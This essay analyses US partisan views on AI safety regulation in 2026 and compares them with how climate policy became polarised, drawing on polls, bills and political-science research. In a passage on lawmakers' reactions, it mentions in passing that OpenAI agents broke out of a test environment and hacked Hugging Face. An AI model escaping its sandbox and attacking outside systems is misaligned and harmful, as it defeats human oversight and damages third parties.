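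Voters on the right and left do not differ much on the risk that AI will destroy humanity. The Politico Poll asked 2,064 adults online about this risk from 13 to 15 September 2026, and Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down the answers by 2024 presidential vote. Among these voters, 61% on the right and 72% on the left saw at least a moderate risk. On each side, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Another 17% on the right and 26% on the left saw a significant risk, and 27% and 29% a moderate one. Warnings from Anthropic researchers had been in the news that week and may have raised the numbers on both sides.

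### Support for rules

Annenberg also asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In early 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans chose "too little". By the summer, 80% and 58% did. The gap went from 24 points to 22, which is practically unchanged given a margin of error of about seven points either way on the summer gap (643 Democrats and 515 Republicans).

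Few people in either party thought there was too much regulation (8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans in the summer). The parties differed mostly because 31% of Republicans were content with the current amount, compared with 12% of Democrats. Some of those Republicans may have been expressing approval of a Republican administration, since the question was about the government's record rather than any particular rule.

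The parties differed less on a Fox News poll question that left out the government's record. The poll asked 1,002 registered voters on 15 to 18 May 2026 whether AI regulation should prioritize protecting the public interest or promoting innovation. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose protecting the public. Sampling error could explain most of that difference. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults, including most people in each party, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

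Voters on the left and right agree less when a proposal is more drastic. In the Politico Poll, 58% of voters on the left wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, while 28% wanted it to continue. Voters on the right also favored a pause, but only by 44% to 40%.

Data centres have become unpopular in both parties. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to a new one nearby rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were opposed, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Environmental damage was the most common reason people gave, appearing in 28% of answers, and only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Opposition to data centres is therefore a poor measure of support for safety rules on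 frontier models.

### Trust in the companies and in government

The partisan gap in trust in AI companies has widened. The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of the 100 most visible companies in America. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* reports that OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in May 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok have also widened. Axios does not give the sample size, and a reputation score combines several ratings, so a 12-point gap in scores is not a 12-point gap in the share of people who trust the company.

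Anthropic is the exception, with a gap of one point and an overall rank of 15th, against 68th for OpenAI. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had infuriated the Trump administration by refusing to drop its limits on using its models to spy on Americans on a large scale or to run autonomous weapons. If Republicans simply adopted the president's view of companies, Anthropic's reputation among them should have fallen. Perhaps many had not heard about the quarrel, or sympathised with the company's reasons. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

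Few voters in either party trust companies to keep AI safe. In December 2025, Demand Progress, a campaign group that favours regulation, published a survey it had commissioned of 2,257 likely voters. Only 8% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety", according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). 81% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans agreed that the big technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. The group's wording invited agreement, but it was the same for voters in both parties.

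The parties differ more on whether they trust government to regulate AI. In a Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States a lot or some to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. The survey took place two months into Trump's second term, and partisans usually trust the federal government more when their own party holds the White House. The gap in trust in the United States might therefore reverse under a Democratic president, even if views on AI stayed the same.

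### China and working with other countries

The May 2026 Fox News poll asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act on its own. About six in ten Democrats chose coordination and about six in ten Republicans chose acting alone, a gap of about 20 points. In the same poll, the parties differed by only six points on protecting the public.

Republicans also give more weight to competition with China. In the AP-NORC poll, they were more likely than Democrats to call it highly important, while Democrats put more weight on limiting environmental harm. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a similar split in the Politico Poll, with Trump's voters especially keen to keep America's lead. In an earlier Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, from December 2025, eight in ten preferred careful development to manage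 risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities of both parties chose careful development, but Republicans were more willing than Democrats to press ahead (Fox News, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

A Republican voter can want safety testing at home and, without contradiction, oppose an international treaty that might let China catch up. A domestic law on audits doesn't raise that objection as directly, although Trump and his allies argue that any rule that slows American companies helps China.

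### How much the issue weighed on votes

In the NBC News exit poll of November 2026, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to MeriTalk. This 26-point gap is one of the largest on any AI question. Among all voters, 23% chose "crucial" and 33% "major", according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (Conley and Jin, 2026) describes a poll of tens of thousands of voters that the research firm SSRS ran for several news outlets, which is probably the source of NBC's figures.

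The question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for reasons that have little to do with AI safety. Many Democratic candidates had also campaigned against data centres, and their supporters had heard more reasons to care. A Republican who disliked data centres had to weigh that against his other reasons for supporting his party. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in its exit poll opposed a data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

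An issue can become partisan even when voters in both parties agree on it, if one party's voters care about it more. Politicians pay attention to the voters who might punish them, and on this evidence Republicans who ignore AI have less to fear from their own voters than Democrats who ignore it.

### What the politicians have done

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. The parties were less united than that vote suggests. Two months later, a House Republican introduced a temporary version of the ban.

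The largest public test of politicians' views came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

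Democrats led the calls for new AI rules, and fewer Republicans joined them, according to CNA's *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. The Democrats included Patty Murray, the party's most senior member on the Senate committee that allocates federal money, and Senators Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly, both possible presidential candidates. Among Republicans, Senator Ted Cruz spoke of "catastrophic risk" on television, Representative Nathaniel Moran warned that Congress could not ignore the subject, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal each wrote to OpenAI, whose agents had broken out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

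Republican leaders took a different position. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump blamed "a lot of negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, suggested that companies worried about the pace could slow themselves down. House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed and rejected an emergency moratorium, although he wanted a summit of political leaders and AI companies. But Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, said that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. He lost to Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who wants to ban superintelligence.

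Later that month Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The Associated Press, in a report on WPXI, said the accord calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety at the companies and leaves open the possibility of regulation. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic despite the company's quarrel with the administration. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, and his administration now calls AI "SI", for super intelligence.

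Many of the most prominent Democratic proposals go in the opposite direction. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, plans a separate bill against models that can improve themselves without human help. The party is divided, and these proposals come from one wing of it.

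Trump's position and a ban are nearly opposite policies. Judging by the polls, many voters in both parties would be comfortable with something in between, such as rules, testing and perhaps a slower pace.

### The bills with sponsors from both parties

Several bills in Congress fall in that middle ground. The table draws on the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey of the proposals, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and on the reports of the September debate.

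| Bill | What it would require | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House, June 2026) | Incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". | Jay Obernolte (Republican), with 11 co-sponsors from both parties |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies must keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. | Ted Lieu (Democrat), who calls it bipartisan |
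| AI Agent Accountability Act | A right to sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. | Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill (in drafting in September 2026) | Companies must test for catastrophic risks and report them. | John Thune (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat), with Ted Cruz |

Who the sponsors are is more informative than how many there are. Obernolte also co-wrote the draft that many safety groups rejected over preemption, Thune leads the Senate's Republicans, and Cruz chairs a committee that oversees the Commerce Department. In July, six House Republicans and Democrats proposed another audit bill, under which the Commerce Department would accredit auditors and appoint an official to oversee AI security, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*,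 a longer version of the same news report.

The FRONTIER Act is a strong measure for a Republican to sponsor. Its emergency power would let one cabinet member stop a company from releasing a model or using it internally. But that official serves the president, so the law's effect would depend a good deal on who was in office. A president who dismisses the danger is unlikely to want the power used.

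By December 2026 none of these bills had become law. The Associated Press found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas could form a final bill, or on whether federal rules should override state ones. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Trump could then veto any that pass. The National Law Review suggests attaching safety provisions to bills that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation, because those are harder for a president to reject.

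Electricity prices have brought the parties together more readily. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill, introduced by Republican Shelley Moore Capito and others, that would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. In its March 2026 framework for AI legislation, the White House called on Congress to limit electricity costs and protect children, among other things. None of the proposals listed by the Associated Press would require safety tests of frontier models.

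### Whether leaders or voters moved first

Most of the partisan gaps on AI that pollsters have measured more than once are not clearly widening. The gap on regulation was stable during 2026, and the gap on data centres was 18 points in Annenberg's first survey and 15 in its second. Republicans were at first more concerned about AI than Democrats, but the two parties later became almost equally concerned. The clear exception is trust in AI companies, where the gap is widening. The gaps on speed and on working with other countries are already large, but they have been measured only once, so their trend is unknown.

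Carmines and Stimson found that politicians moved before voters on race. Republicans' growing trust in AI companies fits that order, because it followed Trump's return to office and his alliance with the industry. So does the fall in Republican concern between 2023 and 2025. But Democratic concern began to rise after 2021, when Joe Biden was president, so Democrats can't have been reacting only to Trump. Axios also suggests that part of the shift comes from younger voters, who lean left and fear for entry-level jobs.

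Opposition to data centres among Republican voters rose by 15 points in about four months while the Republican president was promoting their construction. Some Republican politicians then changed course. In 2025 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development", and in 2026 he announced a halt to new data centre permits. People who live near a data centre can judge its noise and its effect on their bills without help from a party. Such direct knowledge seems to weaken party cues, but it is much harder to get about how a frontier model behaves in testing.

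The parties' leaders have moved apart on safety rules, but so far Republican voters have not followed Trump. One reason may be that many people don't yet connect the issue with a party. Few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% of respondents answered "about the same", the highest share for any area (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026).

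But the same question shows how quickly a leader's name can divide people. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Harris would have done better, a gap of 65 points. That was the smallest gap among the eight issues, compared with 75 or 76 points for immigration, inflation and the economy, but it was nearly three times the gap on whether the government had done too little. Part of the 65-point gap is loyalty to a candidate, so it does not measure how much opinion about a rule would change if Trump or the Democrats endorsed it. Researchers would have to repeat Cohen's welfare experiment with an AI rule to find that out, and none of these surveys did so.

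Zaller's model suggests that if leaders keep disagreeing, the Republicans who follow politics most closely would turn against regulation before the rest of their party. Averages for all Republicans, like those above, could hide the start of that change.

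## How the environment and climate became party issues

Climate change has already gone through the shift that Zaller's model would predict for AI. Congress has voted on environmental laws for more than fifty years, and pollsters have asked about them for nearly as long. The order of events is therefore fairly well known, but people still disagree about the cause.

### Half a century of votes

Most major American environmental laws date from the 1970s. They dealt with pollution people could see and smell, such as smog in Los Angeles and the oil on Ohio's Cuyahoga River, which caught fire in 1969. Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed several of these laws and created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). When he vetoed the Clean Water Act because of its cost, Republicans in both chambers helped override the veto.

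| Year | Measure | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Clean Air Act | 374–1 | 73–0 |
| 1972 | Clean Water Act, over Nixon's veto | 247–23 | 52–12 |
| 1990 | Clean Air Act Amendments | 401–25 | 89–10 |
| 1997 | Byrd–Hagel resolution on climate treaties | no vote | 95–0 |
| 2009 | Waxman–Markey climate bill | 219–212 (8 Republicans in favour) | no vote |
| 2022 | Inflation Reduction Act | 220–207 (no Republicans in favour) | 51–50 (no Republicans in favour) |
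| 2025 | Budget law cutting clean energy tax credits | 218–214 (no Democrats in favour) | 51–50 (no Democrats in favour) |

The parties' agreement lasted through the 1980s and extended to treaties. The Senate unanimously ratified the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and President Reagan praised it. In 1992 the Senate approved the United Nations climate convention without recording individual votes, though the convention committed the country to very little.

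The first expensive proposal came in 1993, when President Clinton asked for a tax on energy measured in British thermal units (BTUs). Industries lobbied for exemptions, each exemption encouraged other industries to ask for one, and the administration settled for a small tax on gasoline. In 1994, Republicans campaigned on the energy tax and gun control, among other issues, and won the House for the first time in 40 years.

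In the Byrd–Hagel vote, which looks like the parties' last moment of harmony, senators agreed only to oppose any treaty that bound the United States and exempted developing countries. Five months later, Vice President Al Gore helped negotiate such a treaty at Kyoto. Clinton signed it but never sent it to the Senate.

The Waxman–Markey bill would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits, a method that President George H. W. Bush had supported in 1990 to reduce acid rain. Forty-four House Democrats voted against it, and the Senate never took it up. The Inflation Reduction Act relied on subsidies, which are easier to win support for than a cap or a tax, but it still got no Republican votes. In 2025, 21 House Republicans asked their leaders to protect its energy credits, some of which paid for factories in Republican districts. Nearly all of them then voted for the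 law that cut many of the credits. President Trump also took the country out of the Paris climate agreement for a second time, and the EPA moved to reverse its endangerment finding, which allows it to regulate carbon emissions as a pollutant (EnviroNews Nigeria, *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions*, 2026).

The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, has scored members of Congress on their environmental votes since the early 1970s. Democrats scored higher from the start, but the parties overlapped widely, with some north-eastern Republicans scoring well above southern Democrats. The gap grew abruptly in the early 1990s. In recent years Democrats have usually averaged above 90 out of 100 and Republicans below 15. The League tends to pick contested votes, so the scores probably exaggerate the gap, but not by enough to change the overall pattern.

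### When voters followed

In the 1970s Democrats were about ten points more likely than Republicans to tell the General Social Survey, a long-running academic poll, that the country spent too little on the environment. Republican concern rose faster in the 1980s and closed the gap. In 1990 more than 70% of each party wanted more spending. Over the next 20 years Democratic support stayed about level, while Republican support fell steeply. Some of the early fall may have been part of a general drop in support for government spending in the early 1990s.

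Opinion on climate change itself divided later. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000) surveyed Americans before and after the public debate over the Kyoto treaty in late 1997. Overall support for action hardly moved, but strong Democrats had shifted towards the Clinton administration's position and strong Republicans away from it. These surveys are better evidence than most because they were taken as the split began. Politicians had divided several years before the public, which matches Carmines and Stimson's account of race.

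Gallup has asked for decades whether people worry "a great deal" about global warming. The partisan gap grew from 14 points in 2000 to 49 in 2017, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*. In March 2026, only 6% of Republicans worried a great deal (Miami Herald, 2026). Democrats have averaged 69% since 2017, according to Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026), so the gap is now probably around 60 points. Gallup put the figure for all adults at 44%, close to the record high, but that overall figure doesn't show how differently the parties have moved.

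Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) draws on a larger sample of 3,524 adults, also from March. 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans attributed warming mostly to human activity, while 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans said the federal government should do more. The latter gap, 56 points, has been at least 51 points throughout the ten years Pew has asked the question, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

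### Explanation one: an organised campaign of doubt

The historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway gave the best-known explanation in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). They followed a small group of physicists, several with careers in Cold War weapons research, who disputed the evidence on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone hole and then climate. One of them, Frederick Seitz, had run a research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, and he helped to found the George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank. On this account, the group only needed to make the public think that scientists still disagreed. Oreskes and Conway think the physicists acted largely out of a conviction that regulation was a step towards socialism.

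In 1989 fossil fuel and manufacturing firms with a direct stake in climate policy set up the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions before it disbanded in 2001. The sociologist Robert Brulle (2014) identified 91 American organisations that opposed climate action and estimated their combined income at a little over $900 million a year from 2003 to 2010. Most of them also worked on other subjects, so they spent less than this on climate, but nobody knows how much less.

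The campaign reached Congress. After the Republicans took the House in 1994, committees invited about as many sceptical scientists as mainstream ones to climate hearings, and newspapers began to report the science as an open dispute.

The denial campaign's effect on voters is harder to find. In their Breakthrough Institute essay, the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula summarise their studies of climate news from 1984 to 2014. Deniers appeared in no more than 25% of articles. Industry groups appeared more often over time, but only 16% of their messages denied the science, mostly around the time of the Kyoto Protocol. The share of coverage that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from almost 45% in 1997 to about 10% in 2014. The partisan gap grew faster as the campaign faded from the news, which suggests that the campaign was not driving public opinion directly.

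George Marshall, founder of the charity Climate Outreach, replied in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* that counting messages does not measure how persuasive they are. He argued that a confident denier with a good story can be more persuasive than a scientist who qualifies every sentence. He also thinks oil companies and think tanks supplied the arguments that others later repeated. Merkley and Stecula accept part of this, saying the campaign may well have influenced Republican politicians. Their main samples also came from newspapers and television, while conservatives heard a good deal about climate on talk radio.

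More recent work focuses less on attitudes to climate and more on attitudes to science in general. *From Doubt to Distrust* found in a survey of 1,808 people that Republicans' lower trust in science accounted for more of the partisan gap than their denial of climate science did. The survey could not show whether the distrust or the denial came first, though, and twenty years of argument about climate may have caused some of the distrust. Magnus, an econometrician, considers social pressure more influential than the media.

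### Explanation two: Republicans reacted to Democrats

Merkley and Stecula argue that Republican voters heard about climate change mostly from Democrats and reacted against the message. Political scientists call a signal from the other party's leaders an out-party cue.

The main study, Merkley and Stecula's *Party Cues in the News* (2020), combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a single measure of climate scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and annual back to 1986. It used software to record how often politicians of each party appeared in climate news and what position they took. At times Democrats appeared in more than half of the stories, and since the 1990s between 90% and 100% of their messages supported climate science or climate policy. Republicans appeared less and less often after 2001, eventually in under 10% of stories. Their messages were mixed. Fewer than 20% cast doubt on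 the science under George W. Bush, and the share opposing the science or the policy exceeded 40% only in Barack Obama's second term.

Republican scepticism about climate change tended to rise after Democratic messages on the issue increased. Merkley and Stecula then tested this effect in an experiment with 3,000 Americans. Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science gave more sceptical answers.

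Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, when three-quarters of Republicans viewed him unfavourably. In 2007 he featured in nearly a quarter of network television reports on climate and more than half of those on Fox News.

Many conservatives reject the scientific consensus on evolution as well as on climate change, but politicians argued constantly about climate and seldom about evolution. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news more closely were more sceptical of climate change but no more sceptical of evolution, as would be expected if politicians caused the doubts about climate. Two polls in swing states in 2011 are also consistent with this explanation. Republicans and Democrats who knew little about climate change held similar views, while the best informed disagreed most.

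Republicans may have disliked the policy as much as the speaker, since Democrats talked about climate most when they were proposing to do something expensive about it. An experiment by Campbell and Kay (2014) supports this. In it, 55% of Republicans accepted a scientific statement about warming when the proposed remedy was a free-market one, and only 22% did when it was regulation. Merkley and Stecula's quarterly data also begin in 2001, when Congress had already been divided for several years, and their explanation does little to explain why Democrats became the main advocates of climate policy in the first place.

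### Explanation three: the movement's alliance with one party

The political scientist David Karol offers one explanation in *Red, Green, and Blue* (2019), which treats parties as coalitions of organised groups, much as Zaller now does. Environmentalists joined the Democratic coalition, the oil, coal and other extractive industries became more firmly Republican, and politicians adjusted to their allies. Over the same decades, conservative southern Democrats and liberal north-eastern Republicans were disappearing from Congress, which widened the gap between the parties without anyone having to change position.

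Jeffrey Heninger puts more weight on people's choices. He wrote *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* (2024), partly with AI safety in mind, for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In his account, summarised in *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, environmentalists and climate scientists sought out Democrats in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still receptive. Badly designed proposals, he argues, then gave fossil fuel companies an opening to ally with the Republicans.

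Some of the history supports him. The Reagan and Bush administrations backed international agreements on the ozone layer and climate, so a belief in small government did not rule out environmental policy. Fossil fuel companies did not strongly favour Republicans before 1990, and most conservative think tanks took no public position on climate until the mid-1990s. Newt Gingrich, who led the Republicans to victory in 1994, had once belonged to the Sierra Club, a large environmental group.

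*A Review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* disputes Heninger's central claim. It objects that he says little about what environmental groups did in the crucial years, does not show that receptive Republicans would have become allies, and eliminates other explanations one by one instead of testing his own. The reviewer's simpler explanation is that environmentalists and fossil fuel companies were bound to clash, and did so in the 1990s because that was when Democrats first proposed policies that threatened the companies' profits.

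The timing of the alliance is also a problem for Heninger's account. The Sierra Club endorsed the Democrat Walter Mondale for president in 1984, but Republican voters' support for environmental spending kept rising for the rest of the decade, so an early endorsement was not enough to split the public. The reviewer's account fits the dates better, although it doesn't explain why fossil fuel companies and their opponents did not divide the parties as completely elsewhere.

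The three explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. Costly proposals and group alliances can explain why politicians divided in the early 1990s, and industry money gave Republican politicians arguments and reasons to use them. Democratic cues better explain how the division spread to voters after 1997. The evidence for this spread is the strongest because it includes experiments. The evidence is weakest for the claim that matters most to activists, that environmentalists could have prevented the split among politicians.

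### Heninger's advice and the evidence behind it

Heninger's most important recommendation is to build alliances with politicians and think tanks in both parties. His evidence is mainly that the climate movement relied on Gore and other Democrats, and the parties then split on the issue. He has no example of an American climate campaign that courted both parties equally from the start and succeeded.

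He also advises activists not to give up on a party once a split has begun. This advice has firmer support, because the gap between the parties on climate was still small in the late 1990s and then more than tripled. In 1995 only one conservative think tank regularly published climate scepticism. Heninger suggests that Gore could have worked with Republicans such as John McCain or Arnold Schwarzenegger in 2006. Gore's organisation tried something similar in 2008 with a television advertisement showing Gingrich and Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic House Speaker, together on a sofa. Gingrich later disowned it while seeking the Republican presidential nomination. Conservative climate groups have made more sustained attempts, with mixed results.

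His third lesson is to avoid proposing bad laws and losing. He cites the energy tax and the Kyoto treaty, and both did give Republicans something to campaign against. But politicians seldom know beforehand which bills will fail, and the supporters of both measures presumably thought they were worth the risk.

Heninger warns against mission creep, the gradual adoption of allies' causes. Large environmental groups now take liberal positions on many other subjects, which plausibly puts off conservatives who care about rivers or wildlife. He acknowledges that it's unclear how far they had done so when the split began, so mission creep may have been a result of the alliance rather than a cause.

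The evidence is stronger for working on local issues. Research on American cities finds local politics less partisan than national politics. Merkley and Stecula cite surveys in which Republican and Democratic state and local policymakers largely agreed on the existence of global warming and on some remedies. Gallup's March 2026 poll adds further support, as 38% of Republicans worried a great deal about pollution of drinking water and 6% worried that much about climate change.

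The last piece of advice is to be honest about uncertainty and to keep facts separate from policy preferences. Heninger cites experiments in which showing people numerical uncertainty barely changed how much they trusted the information. As a warning, he gives the example of Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator who said publicly in the late 1980s that acting on global warming would be right for energy policy even if the theory turned out to be wrong. Sceptics could easily use that remark against him.

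### Countries that did not split

In 2021, Pew asked people in 17 advanced economies whether they would change how they lived to reduce the effects of climate change. The left and the right did not differ significantly in seven countries. The gap in the United States was nearly twice as large as in any other country. France and South Korea had almost no gap, although their politics is about as partisan as America's on other matters. Heninger takes this to mean that the American split was avoidable. The comparison is a serious objection to any theory that division is inevitable once an issue threatens business or requires regulation.

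The usual objection is that the United States is too unusual for comparisons with other countries to be very informative. It has two parties, primary elections that reward loyalty, and a large domestic fossil fuel industry with jobs concentrated in particular states. Australia, another big producer, also fought bitterly over climate and repealed its carbon price in 2014. Pew asked about personal habits, and people can agree to recycle without agreeing on a carbon tax. Where the left and right did differ, the left was more willing to change its habits, which suggests a general left-right difference that American politics made larger. Party agreement can also end, as it has begun to in Britain, where the Conservatives now oppose parts of the climate policy they once led.

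So climate change could have stayed bipartisan in a country with different institutions, but that is of limited help to American advocates, who have to work within their own.

### How AI compares

The partisan gap among voters on AI in 2026 is roughly similar to the gap on climate in 2000. It was 22 points this summer on whether government has done too little about AI, compared with 14 points on worry about warming in 2000. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, and the gap on AI could widen or narrow.

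Climate change and AI both involve a concentrated industry. Fossil fuel companies attacked the science when they faced proposals that would have ended much of their business. The heads of several AI companies say publicly that their technology could be catastrophic, and some have asked for federal rules. How they behave will probably depend on what advocates demand. An audit requirement costs a large developer little, but a halt to advanced development would threaten its whole business, much as deep emission cuts threatened coal. The AI industry's party loyalty is also recent, as the oil companies' was in 1990. Most large developers are based in California, a Democratic state, though many of their investors now back Trump.

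Consumer costs look like less of a political problem for AI safety than for climate policy. An energy tax or a carbon price shows up in household bills, which gave opponents a simple line of attack. Safety tests for frontier models would cost the public almost nothing directly. Where data centres' demand for electricity raises household bills, people are angry at the industry rather than at those who want to regulate it.

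**A global problem.** AI is a global problem in nearly the same way as climate change. In 1997, senators objected that a climate treaty would restrain America but not China and India, and Trump's allies now say that any slowdown in AI would give China the lead. Republican and Democratic voters already differ by about 20 points on whether to coordinate with other countries. An AI treaty would be more vulnerable than a domestic safety law to the argument that it holds back only America, just as the Kyoto Protocol was more vulnerable than the Clean Air Act.

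Climate change had an early messenger tied to a party, Al Gore, and AI safety has no equivalent so far. Researchers and company founders gave most of the early warnings about AI, and Republicans such as Hawley joined in. The risk of a partisan messenger is growing, however, because Democrats have led the recent calls for new rules and some of them are likely to run for president in 2028. If one of them becomes the face of AI safety, Merkley and Stecula's findings suggest that some Republican voters will turn against it, even without prompting from Trump.

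The environmental laws of the 1970s followed harm that people could see, whereas the worst effects of climate change seemed decades away. An essay in Resources, a magazine about environmental economics, calls AI "like climate change on steroids" because some experts expect catastrophic risks within a few years. People can already see data centres, and they may soon see job losses. But visible damage doesn't guarantee agreement. After years of severe fires, storms and heatwaves, only about a fifth of Republicans in the 2026 Pew survey said that climate change was harming people.

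AI is also at a disadvantage compared with climate in 1990, because an issue that becomes prominent today reaches people through politicians almost at once. The Breakthrough Institute's essay cites research showing that politicians appeared in about a third of news stories in the late 1970s and two-thirds by 2016, and the parties' voters now dislike each other far more. Climate took nearly a decade to go from a unanimous vote on the Montreal Protocol to a divided public.

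## What conservative climate groups achieved

Merkley and Stecula's work suggests that Republicans turned against climate science partly because they heard about it from Democrats. If that is right, fellow conservatives should be able to win some of them back, and several right-of-center groups have tried.

### The groups and what they asked for

| Group | Started | Main funding | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
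| Evangelical Climate Initiative | 2006 | Grants from large secular foundations | A federal law to cut carbon emissions through market methods |
| republicEn | 2012 | Its host centre at George Mason University, which receives foundation grants | A carbon tax, with equal cuts in other taxes |
| Citizens for Responsible Energy Solutions (CRES) | 2013 | Donors whom it doesn't have to name | Clean energy policies, and the election of Republicans who support them |
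| ClearPath | 2014 | Jay Faison, a North Carolina businessman | Nuclear power, hydropower, natural gas and energy research |
| Climate Solutions Caucus | 2016 | No large budget; the volunteer group Citizens' Climate Lobby promoted it | Discussion between House members of both parties |
| Climate Leadership Council | 2017 | Companies, including ExxonMobil, and private donors | A carbon fee, paid back to the public |
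| American Conservation Coalition | 2017 | Private donations | Conservation and clean energy with little new regulation |

The Evangelical Climate Initiative was the earliest of these groups. In February 2006, 86 evangelical leaders, including the pastor Rick Warren, called for a federal law to limit carbon dioxide. Other prominent evangelicals, including James Dobson of Focus on the Family, had already urged the National Association of Evangelicals to take no position on climate change, and it took none. White evangelical Protestants are still among the Americans least likely to say that human activity causes warming.

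Bob Inglis, who founded republicEn, represented South Carolina in the House for six terms. In The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*, he recalls that when he first reached Congress he knew only that Al Gore wanted action on climate, and "that was the end of the inquiry for me". Trips to Antarctica and the Great Barrier Reef with the House Science Committee helped change his mind. He voted against the Waxman–Markey bill in 2009 and proposed a carbon tax instead. The Rice Thresher's *Former Republican representative speaks on climate change proposal at College Republicans event* (2020) reports the version he described to college Republicans, which would start at $15 a ton and rise to $100 over thirty years while income taxes fell.

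In June 2010 Inglis lost his party's primary runoff to Trey Gowdy, a local prosecutor, by 71% to 29%. He later told an interviewer that saying climate change was real had been his "most enduring heresy", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *GOPers Learn the Perils of Being 'Politically Incorrect' on Climate*. But voters had other complaints. He had supported the 2008 bank bailout and told activists to turn off the broadcaster Glenn Beck, as Fox News reported at the time. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Rep. Bob Inglis (R) of South Carolina*, he attributed his loss to his refusal to repeat conspiracy theories about President Obama. His defeat is weak evidence that accepting climate change could by itself end a Republican's career, though it probably discouraged his colleagues from taking the same position.

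Inglis still argues for a price on carbon. In mid-2026 republicEn listed his talks on the subject to Rotary clubs and county Republican groups, mostly in South Carolina.

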